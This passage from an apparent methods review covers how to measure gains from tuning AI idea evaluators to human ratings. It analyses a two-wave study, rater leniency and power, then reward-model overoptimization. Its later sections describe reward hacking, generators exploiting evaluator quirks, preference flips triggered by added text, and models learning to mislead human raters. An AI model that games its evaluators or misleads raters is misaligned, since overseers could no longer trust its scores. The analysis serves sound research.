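Political scientists use fixed descriptions to compare ratings from different people rather than from different dates. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted their ruling party out of office. The respondents also rated several invented people on the same scale. One of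 them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote and suffers in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that a person uses the scale in the same way for the characters as for themselves. The equivalent for a control idea is that leniency shifts ratings of the control and the tuned ideas equally. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of influence in a given character, apart from random error. The equivalent for a control idea is that raters see the same quality in it on both dates, which fails if the second reading makes the idea clearer.

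Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. People described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were really descriptions of themselves. If people use the scale consistently, the two ratings should match.

King and colleagues also show what a second anchor adds. If a person rates a low anchor *z*₁, a high anchor *z*₂ and the item of interest *y*, then

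position of the item = (*y* − *z*₁) ÷ (*z*₂ − *z*₁)

The result is 0 for an item rated the same as the low control and 1 for an item rated the same as the high one. Using both controls corrects for a stretched or compressed scale as well as a shifted one. Suppose a rater gives two control ideas 4 and 8 in March, then 5 and 8 in April, having become more generous only towards weaker ideas. A new idea rated 6.5 in April is halfway between the controls, so it would have got a 6 in March. Correcting with the high control alone would leave it at 6.5, and correcting with the low control alone would lower it to 5.5.

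A second control is therefore valuable when the first is rated far above the AI ideas. But the formula divides by the difference between two noisy ratings. If each rating has 1.6 points of noise, one person's true gap of 3 points could easily be measured as 1 or 5, so the formula is safer to use on averages over many people.

### Rating old and new ideas in the same session

A simpler way to deal with leniency is to have people rate the old and new items together. For *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (2014), Graham, Baldwin and colleagues collected translations from the best systems of 2007 and 2012 and had crowd workers rate them on a 100-point scale. The translations from both years were mixed together, so any leniency raised both years' scores equally.

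But the two sets of systems had translated different texts, and the 2012 texts were harder. Graham and colleagues corrected for this with a different kind of control, a single current system that translated both sets. Its fluency score was 5.9 points lower on the 2012 texts. The best systems had gained 4.5 points, so the estimated improvement was 10.4 points. This is the same subtraction used to correct for leniency, and it has the same main assumption: it works only if harder texts lower every system's score by the same number of points. In English-to-German translation, the correction reduced a raw fluency gain of 1.8 points to zero, because the control had scored 1.8 points higher on the newer texts.

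For idea generators, the equivalent is to let the old and the tuned evaluator each choose from the same pool, then mix their choices in one survey. For each rater,

average of new ideas − average of old ideas = (*q*₂ − *q*₁) + noise

Rating old and tuned choices in the same survey cancels leniency without a control item. If the survey has room for seven ideas, three old choices and four tuned ones would give a quarter of the noise variance of the two-round design with six ideas and one control. This design also measures the difference by the standard people hold that day. In the reweighting example, it would give the correct April result, −0.25, without the need to choose a control. It would not show that the same ideas had been better by the March standard unless people also made the comparison in March.

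Studies of synthetic speech support comparing ratings from the same session. In 2021, Cooper and Yamagishi put systems from past competitions into one large test. The order within each competition barely changed (the new ratings correlated with the originals at 0.91 to 0.99), but the scores shifted, in one competition by a typical 0.77 points on the five-point scale. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from 2013 alongside four modern ones, and the old systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. Comparing the modern systems' new scores with the old systems' published scores would have underestimated the progress.

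The size of a difference between two items rated in the same session still depends on what else is in the survey. Among the 11 best speech systems, only two pairs differed significantly when listeners heard all 187 systems, but 25 pairs did when listeners heard only those 11. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that a narrow range of quality can make a small difference look large. An advantage of half a point in a survey of similar ideas might be much smaller in a survey that also included terrible ones.

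People also need to see the old and new ideas under equal conditions. If they have already read the old ones, memory affects only one side of the comparison. To avoid this, both evaluators should choose again from ideas that people haven't read, and nobody should be told which evaluator chose which idea.

### Choosing between two ideas

Gu and colleagues used blind pairwise comparison, which has no rating scale, so ceiling effects and the meaning of a point don't matter either.

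A pairwise choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. Graham and colleagues criticize rankings of translations because a winning system may be far better than its rivals or only slightly better. Pairwise choices also make progress hard to track. If this year's system beats last year's in 60% of pairs, and next year's beats this year's in 60%, nobody can add the two results without a model of how win rates relate to quality.

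Such a model can also be used to estimate how many more comparisons are needed when raters only choose between two ideas, since a choice doesn't record how much better one idea seemed. If each judgment has bell-shaped noise of 1.6 points and the new idea is always half a point better than the old one, raters would pick the new idea about 59% of the time. Detecting that advantage with an 80% chance would take about 250 choices. If raters instead scored both ideas in each pair, about 160 pairs would be enough.

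Removing the scale does not make people consistent either. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of Progress in Machine Translation*, point out that agreement between judges is not particularly high even when they only have to say whether one translation is better than another. Inconsistent choices pull the win rate towards 50%, so a modest win rate can mean either that the new ideas are only slightly better or that the raters found the pairs hard to judge.

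## What the two-wave study shows about the gain

In the revised version of the Duke study, participants rated the aligned evaluator's picks 0.29 points higher than the AI ideas they had seen in Wave 1. Their rating of the unchanged control idea rose by 0.44 points. After subtracting that rise, Zhang and colleagues report a corrected gain of −0.156 points (95% confidence interval −0.766 to 0.454, P = 0.611). Chance could easily account for the difference from zero.

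The first version gave a corrected gain of −0.333 points (95% confidence interval −0.861 to 0.194, P = 0.211). The raw gain was almost the same in both versions, but the control rose more in the first because the team had left out three people whose ratings of it were very inconsistent. The table also includes the smaller samples from the revised version's outlier checks, with corrected gains calculated from the published averages.

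| Sample | Raters | Raw gain | Control's rise | Corrected gain | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 57 | +0.28 | +0.61 | −0.33 | 0.211 |
| Revised version, everyone | 63 | +0.29 | +0.44 | −0.16 | 0.611 |
| Without one person | 62 | +0.29 | +0.31 | −0.02 | 0.954 |
| Without three people | 60 | +0.34 | +0.48 | −0.14 | 0.609 |
| Without four people | 59 | +0.36 | +0.41 | −0.05 | 0.845 |

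No sample shows a significant gain or loss, however the team treated outliers, but the size of the estimate depends on that treatment. Leaving out the one participant whose rating of the control rose by nine points moves the corrected gain from −0.16 to almost exactly zero. The −0.33 in the first version is therefore poor evidence that tuning made the ideas worse.

On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in a participant's Wave 2 survey had already appeared in Wave 1, so tuning could not have improved them. Among the ideas that appeared only once, the raw gain was 0.57 points and the corrected gain was 0.12 (P = 0.703). That P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way on the corrected gain.

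### Why the authors call the gain transient

Zhang and colleagues found that fitting the evaluator brought its scores closer to the Wave 1 ratings, and that people then gave the newly selected ideas higher ratings. But the rise disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in the control. They conclude that the improvements from tuning to one round of ratings were "transient rather than persistent", because the evaluator had learned a standard that people no longer applied in the same way. They also warn that errors will build up if later studies use such inflated gains as their baseline.

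The warning is reasonable, because a team that ran the same study without a control would have reported a gain of 0.29 points and could not have told how much of it was leniency. The word "transient" is harder to defend, because it implies a real gain that later faded, and there was no real gain if leniency produced the whole rise.

### How large a gain the study could have missed

A result that isn't significant does not show that there is no effect, though Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that about half of research papers make this mistake. The Duke interval, from −0.766 to 0.454, includes both zero and the full raw gain of 0.29. The data are therefore compatible with tuning having done nothing and also with leniency having added nothing to the raw gain.

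The calculations that follow are not in the Duke paper, but its published interval is enough to make them. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. This one is 1.22 points wide, so the standard error is about 0.305. The usual standard for a reliable study is an 80% chance of a significant result when the effect is real. According to MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide from an American social policy research organization, this requires a true effect of at least 2.83 standard errors:

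2.83 × 0.305 = 0.86 points

The study could therefore reliably detect only a gain about three times as large as the raw gain. If the true gain was 0.29 points, the study had about a 16% chance of producing a significant result.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so the number needed to detect a gain of 0.29 points is

63 × (0.86 ÷ 0.29)² ≈ 550

For the gain of half a point that the evaluator's reported correlations predicted, about 190 raters would have been enough.

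These calculations use gains chosen for their practical interest instead of the corrected estimate. As *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains, power calculated from a study's own estimate only repeats the information in the P-value. A result with a P-value of 0.05 always has an "observed power" of 50%.

The study does give some evidence against larger gains. A likelihood ratio can measure this evidence by comparing how probable the data would be under two hypotheses. With bell-shaped errors, the Duke result is about 2.6 times as probable if there was no gain as if the gain was 0.29 points, and about 9 times as probable as if the gain was half a point. Halsey cites a convention that a ratio of 8 is moderately strong evidence and 32 is strong, so the evidence is weak against a gain of 0.29 points and moderately strong against a gain of half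 a point.

Another approach is to decide in advance the smallest gain that would matter, then check whether the data rule out gains that large. Halsey recommends using a 90% interval for this, which here runs from about −0.67 to 0.35. A developer who had decided beforehand that tuning was worthwhile only if it added at least 0.4 points could take the study as a reason not to tune, but one for whom 0.3 points would be enough could not.

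Most of the uncertainty in the corrected gain probably comes from the single control. The average change in the control's rating has a standard error of 0.28, nearly as large as the gain's 0.305.

### Whether the control idea was the right yardstick

All of these figures depend on the assumption that people's leniency toward AI ideas increased as much as their leniency toward the human-written control. The study includes two other sets of unchanged ideas that can test this assumption, and their ratings changed less than the control's.

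One set consists of the AI ideas that appeared in both waves. The paper's averages imply how much their ratings changed, because the raw gain for the whole batch is a weighted average of the gain for the 3.22 new ideas and the change, *x*, for the 2.78 repeated ones:

0.29 = (3.22 ÷ 6) × 0.57 + (2.78 ÷ 6) × *x*

The first term is 0.306, slightly more than 0.29, so *x* is about −0.03. By this estimate, people rated the repeated AI ideas almost the same as they had the first time.

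The calculation treats everyone as having had the same number of repeated ideas. If people with many repeats also had unusual changes in their ratings, the true figure would be different. Rounding in the published averages can only move *x* between about −0.05 and −0.02. Chance could move it further. With about 175 repeated ideas and as much noise in each rating as the control had, the margin of error is about a third of a point either way, and wider if some people became more lenient than others. The gap between these ideas and the control could also be due to chance.

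The other set comes from the side experiment with 24 non-faculty participants, whose ratings of seven unchanged ideas rose by an average of 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.51). The team ran the experiment to test the effect of repeating a survey, but it also indicates how much ratings of mostly AI-generated ideas rise without any tuning.

The corrected gain looks quite different depending on which change is subtracted. Only the first row uses the team's own correction.

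| Unchanged ideas used as the yardstick | Their change | Corrected gain, all ideas | Corrected gain, new ideas only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control idea | +0.44 | −0.16 | +0.12 |
| All seven ideas, rated by the group of 24 | +0.13 | +0.16 | +0.44 |
| AI ideas that appeared in both waves | about −0.03 | +0.32 | +0.60 |

None of the positive figures establishes a gain. The bottom-right figure probably has a margin of error of at least half a point. But the claim that the gain vanished after correction depends on the control idea, and the repeated AI ideas are in some ways a better baseline. They are the same kind of text as the ideas under test and came from the same pool, and there are nearly three times as many of them.

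The ideas rated in both waves have one weakness that the control does not, because the aligned evaluator picked them after the team had fitted it to some of the same Wave 1 ratings. An idea that got a high Wave 1 rating by luck was slightly more likely to be picked again, and its second rating would then tend to fall, hiding some of any increase in leniency. This effect should be small, probably less than a tenth of a point on average, because only a third of the raters had supplied ratings for the fitting and each rated idea was one of about 200 that together determined a few weights.

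Zhang and colleagues say that reading AI-generated ideas may have changed the baseline against which participants judged the human-written control idea, and that their design cannot fully isolate this effect. If the control's rating rose because the AI ideas made it look better by comparison, subtracting that rise would remove a real gain.

Some of the 24 people in the side experiment may also be among the 63 in the main study. The paper's account of recruitment lists 54 Wave 1 responses from people who were not faculty, but the main study's 42 non-faculty participants plus these 24 make 66. Unless the team recruited the 24 separately, at least 12 of them must be in both groups.

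If all 24 are among the 63, only the other 39 participants would have tested the tuned selection. The 24 saw the same six AI ideas twice, which would account for 144 of the roughly 175 repeats and leave fewer than one for each of the 39. The 24 could not have shown a gain from tuning, so including them would have diluted the raw gain, and the 0.57 for new ideas would better measure the effect of tuning. The bottom two rows of the table would also rest largely on the same ratings. The team has published its survey responses, and matching the ideas each person saw in the two waves would show whether all 24 are among the 63.

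### Other reasons the gain could be small

Even if the control worked perfectly, changing standards would be only one possible explanation for a corrected gain near zero.

The team may have fitted the evaluator to the wrong people's preferences. The ratings it used came from 41 faculty members, but 42 of the 63 people who judged the result were postdocs, students or research staff. If this mismatch limited the gain, the gain should be larger among the 21 faculty members than among the other judges. The study is too small to test this. If individual results vary as much within each group as they do overall, the two gains would have to differ by about 1.8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

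The evaluator may also have been too weak. Its correlation with the Wave 1 ratings was only 0.320, though no single formula can do very well when reviewers disagree. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) measured that disagreement with expert ratings of 98 research proposals, half of them AI-generated, which Si and colleagues had collected. Most proposals had two or three ratings. The calculation repeatedly split each proposal's ratings into two halves, correlated the halves, and scaled up the result to estimate the reliability of the full set:

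adjusted correlation = 2*ρ* ÷ (1 + *ρ*)

The split-half reliability was 0.415, with a 95% interval from 0.113 to 0.605. This implies a correlation *ρ* of about 0.26 between the two halves, which is mostly the correlation between one reviewer and another. A formula that perfectly captured what the reviewers have in common would correlate with any one reviewer's ratings at √0.26, or about 0.5. The 95% interval for reliability puts this correlation between about 0.25 and 0.65.

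If the same ceiling applied at Duke, an evaluator that reached it could have produced a gain of about 1.2 points over the old one, using the formula that predicted half a point for the actual evaluator. The study would probably have detected a gain that large. But the ceiling would be difficult to reach because experts disagree so often. When two or more of the researchers recruited by Chen and colleagues judged the same pair of AI-generated ideas, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a vote for each side.

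Repetition could also have lowered the Wave 2 ratings, though the study did not test this. Every AI idea a participant saw was built partly on the same article. By Wave 2, the participant had already read six proposals for extending that article, so a seventh may have seemed less original than it would have a month earlier. This would lower the ratings of the new ideas whichever evaluator had chosen them, and a control based on a different paper would not reveal it.

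The study could have separated such effects from tuning only if participants in Wave 2 had also seen ideas newly chosen by the old evaluator. Clinical researchers face a similar problem in platform trials, which add new treatments over time and can share one control group among them. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* distinguishes patients who joined the control group before a treatment entered the trial from those who joined afterwards. Pooling the two groups can bias the comparison if outcomes change over time, for instance because standard care improves. In the Duke study, all the old evaluator's picks that the new one rejected are like the patients who joined before the treatment, since people rated them only in Wave 1.

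### Why the study cannot tell a faded gain from an absent one

To show that a gain faded, researchers need four sets of ratings: the old and the tuned selection, each rated in both waves. The Duke study has only two of these sets, except for the ideas that both evaluators chose.

| | Old evaluator's picks | Aligned evaluator's picks |
|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Rated | Not rated |
| Wave 2 | Not rated | Rated |

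The two-wave study cannot distinguish a gain that disappeared from one that never existed. If the aligned evaluator's picks were half a point better by Wave 1 standards but lost that advantage by Wave 2, the ratings in the two filled cells and the control's ratings would be the same as if the picks had never been better. No statistical correction can separate these cases, and adding raters would only measure the same two cells more precisely.

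The ideas that both evaluators chose have ratings from both waves, but those ratings can't replace the missing ones, because these ideas contribute equally to both selections. The comparison depends on how people would have rated the ideas on which the evaluators disagreed.

The team could have filled the empty cell in Wave 1, even though the aligned evaluator didn't exist until people had finished rating. It could have asked participants to rate some extra ideas, drawn at random from the pool, and kept those ratings out of the fitting. The finished evaluator could then have scored the extra ideas. If the ones it scored highest had better Wave 1 ratings than the ones the old evaluator scored highest, the tuning would have produced a real gain in the judgment of Wave 1 raters.

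### A design that could separate them

Zhang and colleagues recommend that later studies repeat unchanged ideas whenever developers update a system, collect ratings in more than two waves, and report how consistently people rate the same item. They also advise including the time between ratings, the time of day and the surrounding ideas in the analysis. For their own design, they propose adding more controls and comparing several arms (groups of ideas selected in different ways).

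A study built along these lines would begin with a round of ratings used only for fitting. The first test would follow within days, before people's standards had much time to change, and further tests might come after one month and six months. At each test, every participant would rate nine ideas in random order, without knowing how anyone had selected them:

- three that only the aligned evaluator ranks among its top picks
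- three that only the old, unaligned evaluator ranks among its top picks
- one reverse-aligned idea, which the aligned evaluator expects people to dislike
- two controls, one of them more original and the other more feasible

All the ideas except the controls would be new each time. At the Duke survey's pace, nine ideas would take roughly 25 to 40 minutes.

The main comparison is between aligned and unaligned ideas in the same survey, so it doesn't need the controls, which would show whether raters' leniency or priorities had changed. The reverse-aligned idea tests whether the evaluator has learned anything. If the Duke evaluator worked as well as its correlation suggests, the ideas it ranks highest should score about 2.4 points higher than those it ranks lowest. If an evaluator can't produce a clear difference even in that comparison, it has no useful advantage that could fade.

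Leaving out the ideas that both evaluators choose makes the comparison much more efficient. At Duke, a gain of 0.29 points across the whole batch would mean a gain of 0.54 points among the ideas the evaluators disagreed on. The table shows how many raters a study would need for an 80% chance of a significant result. It assumes that one person's ratings of ideas within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that tuning helps everyone equally.

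| What the study would test | Assumed difference in points | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether aligned ideas beat reverse-aligned ones | 1.2 (half the predicted gap) | 30 |
| Whether aligned ideas beat unaligned ones on the same day | 0.54 | 75 |
| Whether that lead has disappeared by a later test | 0.54 | 150 |
| Whether that lead has halved by a later test | 0.27 | 590 |

This design could detect the gain with 75 raters, slightly more than took part at Duke. The original design would have needed about 550 to detect the same gain. If the benefit of tuning varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point, the two-wave design needs about 100. Detecting a partial fade would take many more raters, because the fade is a small change in a difference that is already small.

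A further arm would help to explain any fade. After each test, the team could fit a new evaluator to the latest ratings and include its picks in the next survey, while leaving the original aligned evaluator unchanged. The results would then point to different diagnoses:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Aligned ideas lead at first but not later, and a refitted evaluator restores the lead | A real gain faded because people's priorities changed |
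| Aligned ideas keep their lead while ratings of everything rise | The gain lasted, and people became more lenient |
| Aligned ideas beat reverse-aligned ones but never unaligned ones | The evaluator works, but tuning did not improve on the old weights |
| Aligned ideas do not beat even reverse-aligned ones | The evaluator learned nothing useful |

The people who supply the ratings used for tuning should include the same mix of professors, students and staff as the people who judge the results, to avoid repeating the mismatch at Duke. The team should also decide before the first test how small a gain would still be worth having, so that a null result can count as evidence that tuning isn't worthwhile.

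Keeping people in the study may be harder than finding them. In the first version of the Duke study, 60 of the 95 people who answered Wave 1 (63%) also completed Wave 2. If a new study lost people at the same rate between rounds, it would have to start with about 375 for 150 to complete a fitting round and two tests. Bao and colleagues got usable ratings from nearly 5% of the scientists they invited, so finding 375 at that rate would take about 8,000 invitations. That is too many for one university, but recruiting more widely would also address another limit that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, that all their participants came from Duke. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one idea generator and one simple way of fitting the evaluator.

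## How tuning to preferences overfits

A tuned system overfits when it does well on the ratings used to tune it but worse on other measures. Overfitting can look like criteria drift, because either can make a gain disappear in the next round of ratings. Overfitting can happen in four ways, only one of which requires the raters to change.

| What goes wrong | Possible with perfectly stable raters? | A test that reveals it |
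|---|---|---|
| The evaluator learns the noise in a small set of ratings | Yes | The same people rate new ideas in the same week |
| The evaluator learns the tastes of particular raters | Yes | Other people rate the ideas in the same week |
| The system exploits features that raters reward but that don't make an idea good | Yes | Someone judges the ideas by a better standard, such as slow expert review or an experiment |
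| The ideas people see change how they rate | No | People who have and haven't seen the system's ideas rate a common set |

A suitable test the day after tuning would reveal the effects of noise, personal tastes and exploitable features. The Duke team first tested its tuned selection weeks later, by which time people's criteria could also have drifted.

### Why the top-rated ideas disappoint

Suppose a researcher rates 20 ideas once each. Her settled opinions of them average 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Each rating also contains noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the estimate from the Duke control idea, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 points. The highest of 20 such ratings is typically 1.87 standard deviations above average, or 5 + 1.87 × 2 = 8.7.

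That idea is probably not as good as its rating. For bell-shaped quality and noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give this formula:

expected quality = average + (rating − average) × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + noise variance)

Here quality makes up 1.44 of a total variance of 4, or 36%, so the expected quality is 5 + 0.36 × 3.7 = 6.3. If the researcher rates the idea again by the same standard, its rating will typically fall by 2.4 points. This is the winner's curse. The top-rated idea is usually both good and lucky, and it is unlikely to be as lucky again. The other 19 ideas will rise by about 0.1 points on average, so the average for all 20 stays the same. If she became stricter, that average would fall.

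More ratings per idea weaken the curse. If four people with the same settled opinions had each rated every idea, the top idea would have an average rating of about 7.7 and an expected quality of 6.9. The overstatement would shrink from 2.4 points to 0.8, and the chosen idea would be half a point better.

The winner's curse inflates the estimate but doesn't make the choice wrong, since a 6.3 is still better than the average idea. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that a person who only wants to pick the best option doesn't need accurate estimates. Developers need them when they report the size of a gain.

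Teams meet the same curse when they compare versions of a system and keep the one with the best results. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement, when the team tests on fresh items, as

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured gains, *h*² is the share of their variance that is real, and *κ* is how many standard deviations the best candidate typically lies above average. For the researcher's 20 ideas, the product is again 0.64 × 2 × 1.87 = 2.4.

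Keeping only the changes that look better in a test can still make a system worse. Suppose a change lowers quality by 1 point, and the test has 1 point of noise. The change will look like an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the measured gain will average 0.5 points, although the true effect is still a loss of 1 point. A team whose proposed changes are mostly harmful could therefore record repeated gains while its system got worse.

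### Too few ratings or too few raters

An evaluator fitted to a small set of ratings partly fits random variation in them rather than the raters' preferences. Gao and colleagues found that language-model evaluators of all sizes did little better than chance when fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

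The Duke team had only about 200 rated ideas, but it used them for little more than adjusting and weighting a language model's scores. Overfitting is a greater risk for flexible evaluators, like the one Bao and colleagues trained on every available pair of hypotheses, which did much worse on new pairs. More ratings, repeated ratings of the same ideas, and penalties on complexity such as Duke's ridge term reduce this risk.

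An evaluator fitted to a few people's ratings can learn their particular tastes, and collecting more ratings from the same people doesn't prevent this. For example, if scientists favor ideas close to their own work, an evaluator fitted to five of them will rate ideas close to those five scientists' work more highly, even when other people use it.

Two earlier estimates give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Under the assumptions used for the Duke data, an evaluator that perfectly captured one person's settled opinions would have a correlation of 0.6 to 0.77 with that person's ratings. The reviews that Si and colleagues collected imply a correlation of only about 0.26 between two reviewers of the same proposal. Together, these figures imply that the evaluator's correlation with someone else's ratings would be only 0.34 to 0.43, so it would lose between a quarter and just over half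 of its advantage with a new user. The estimates come from different people and proposals, so the true loss could lie outside this range.

For a fixed number of ratings, a developer can reduce this loss by asking many people for a few ratings each. The Duke team did this, but only with faculty, and averaging over professors cannot remove a taste they share. If the tool will only serve the person who rated for it, learning that person's tastes is the purpose.

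### Overoptimization curves

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In tuning, this can mean that the evaluator's scores rise while people's ratings do not, or that people's ratings rise while the ideas get no better. A new round of ratings exposes the first problem but not the second.

Gao and colleagues measured the first problem in 2022. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller evaluators on its ratings, then optimized against those evaluators in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, a generator wrote *n* answers and the evaluator picked the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores were used to train the generator.

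They tracked how far each method moved the system from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the tuned system's outputs have the same distribution as the original's, and grows as they become less alike. For best-of-*n*, it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the stand-in's average score changed by

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

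reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* describes how quickly optimization helps at first, and *β* describes how quickly the evaluator's errors take over. Both curves rise, peak and fall, while the evaluator's own score keeps climbing. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would be gone by *d* = 4. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

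The stand-in was a fixed model, so changing standards over time can't explain these declines. Bell-shaped noise can't explain them either, because under the winner's curse formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines mostly to outputs unlike any the evaluator was fitted to. For example, an evaluator might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

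*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) contains an extreme example without noise. The true outcome rises with the amount of a treatment, peaks, and falls to zero at the maximum amount, but the fitted model doesn't capture the decline and recommends the maximum. If the outcome peaks at 10 when the treatment is at 80% of the maximum, the model predicts 9 at the maximum, where the true outcome is 0. Fitting the model on one half of the data and testing it on the other doesn't prevent this, because optimization moves to a region where the data provide little information. For the same reason, an evaluator's accuracy on set-aside ideas from an old batch is a poor guide to its accuracy on ideas written to score well on it.

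Later work has extended and qualified the 2022 results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate evaluator, so removing the evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained on written criteria. In a medical test, a more trusted measure of quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the score used for training rose to 72%. In a science test, the trusted measure fell 22 points from its peak.

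A decline is not certain, however. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for best-of-*n* and similar methods, stronger selection either always helps, always hurts, or switches from one to the other exactly once. Some evaluator errors are also harmless. In an example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an evaluator scores every output too high by the same amount but still ranks them perfectly, so stronger selection never hurts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, is therefore too sweeping when it says that too much training against a flawed score will eventually lower quality.

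The main revision concerns the amount of data, whose effect Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to fit the evaluator and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. They fitted evaluators to between 600 and 300,000 verdicts from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then found the best gain each could produce. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the verdicts contained no noise, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were flipped. For the smallest evaluator, log *M* without the square root fitted about equally well.

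Either way, extra data brings diminishing returns. By the square-root formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers with few ratings should optimize less. The team has not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a generator.

### Choosing six ideas from 100, or training the generator

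The Duke selection applied little optimization pressure. Choosing the top three of 50 ideas corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.2, roughly the same as taking the best of 24. Taking the best of 60,000 corresponds to about 10, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*. They warn against using KL to compare different methods, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

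Aouad and colleagues also prove that, if quality is normally distributed, a KL divergence of *K* can raise the average by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For a *K* of 2.2, the limit is 2.1 standard deviations, close to the 1.9 that a perfect evaluator could reach in the Duke pool. At such a small divergence, an evaluator may be useless but can do little damage, because the ideas it picks come from the same generator as the ones people rated.

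Training is riskier because it changes what the generator writes. If an evaluator gives extra points to proposals that promise "a rigorous ablation study", two or three proposals in a pool of 50 may get points they don't deserve, but a generator in training may learn to put the phrase in every proposal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes something similar in a system that rewrote its own instructions. One rewrite raised the agreement between a model's explanations and a reference from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the reference's wording, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

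Heavier optimization can also achieve more before results start to decline. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-*n*. That fits the large margins that Gu and colleagues and Tong and colleagues got from training. But a comparison at only one level of optimization can't show whether a system has passed its peak.

Fresh ratings postpone the decline. If developers split a training run of length *d* into *k* equal stages and refit the evaluator before each, Gao and colleagues' formula gives a final gain of

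*k* × (*d*/*k*) × (*α* − *β* log(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d* + *β* log *k*)

The benefit, *βd* log *k*, grows more slowly with each added stage, so going from four stages to eight adds only as much as going from one to two. The formula assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same at every stage, which the team did not test.

Refitting helps here, even though the judge's standards are fixed, because it trains the evaluator on the generator's newest outputs. A developer who sees ratings recover after refitting an evaluator therefore can't conclude that people's preferences had changed, unless the generator stayed the same in the meantime.

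### Evaluators that react to the wrong things

A generator in training might exploit a reward model's sensitivity to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether reward models keep their preferences when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Asked when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, one model preferred the right answer at first. It switched to the wrong answer after the researchers added a warning to the right one and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and safe. Paraphrases could also reverse preferences.

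The team searched for paraphrases that reversed the preference and kept only those that did, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary rewording has this effect. But training a generator is also a search for whatever scores well. The team's most reliable repair restored the right preference in 81% to 100% of cases where sentences had been added, but in only 21% to 82% of cases where the text had been paraphrased. It also had to learn from examples of the manipulation, which a developer may not have until a generator has discovered it.

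Judges that follow written criteria can have the opposite problem and react too little when the answer or the criterion changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked a language model whether answers to health questions met a criterion, then replaced answers that met it with ones that violated it. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A classifier that read only the criteria, not the answers, predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance.

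The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, some of which may have been faulty. Current judges may do much better. If a judge tends to score high or low on a particular criterion, this doesn't affect the ranking of ideas scored on that same criterion, because all the scores shift together. It is a more serious problem if the judge's scores barely depend on the idea, because fitting them to human ratings can't recover information they don't contain.

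### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when ratings rise but quality doesn't. They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

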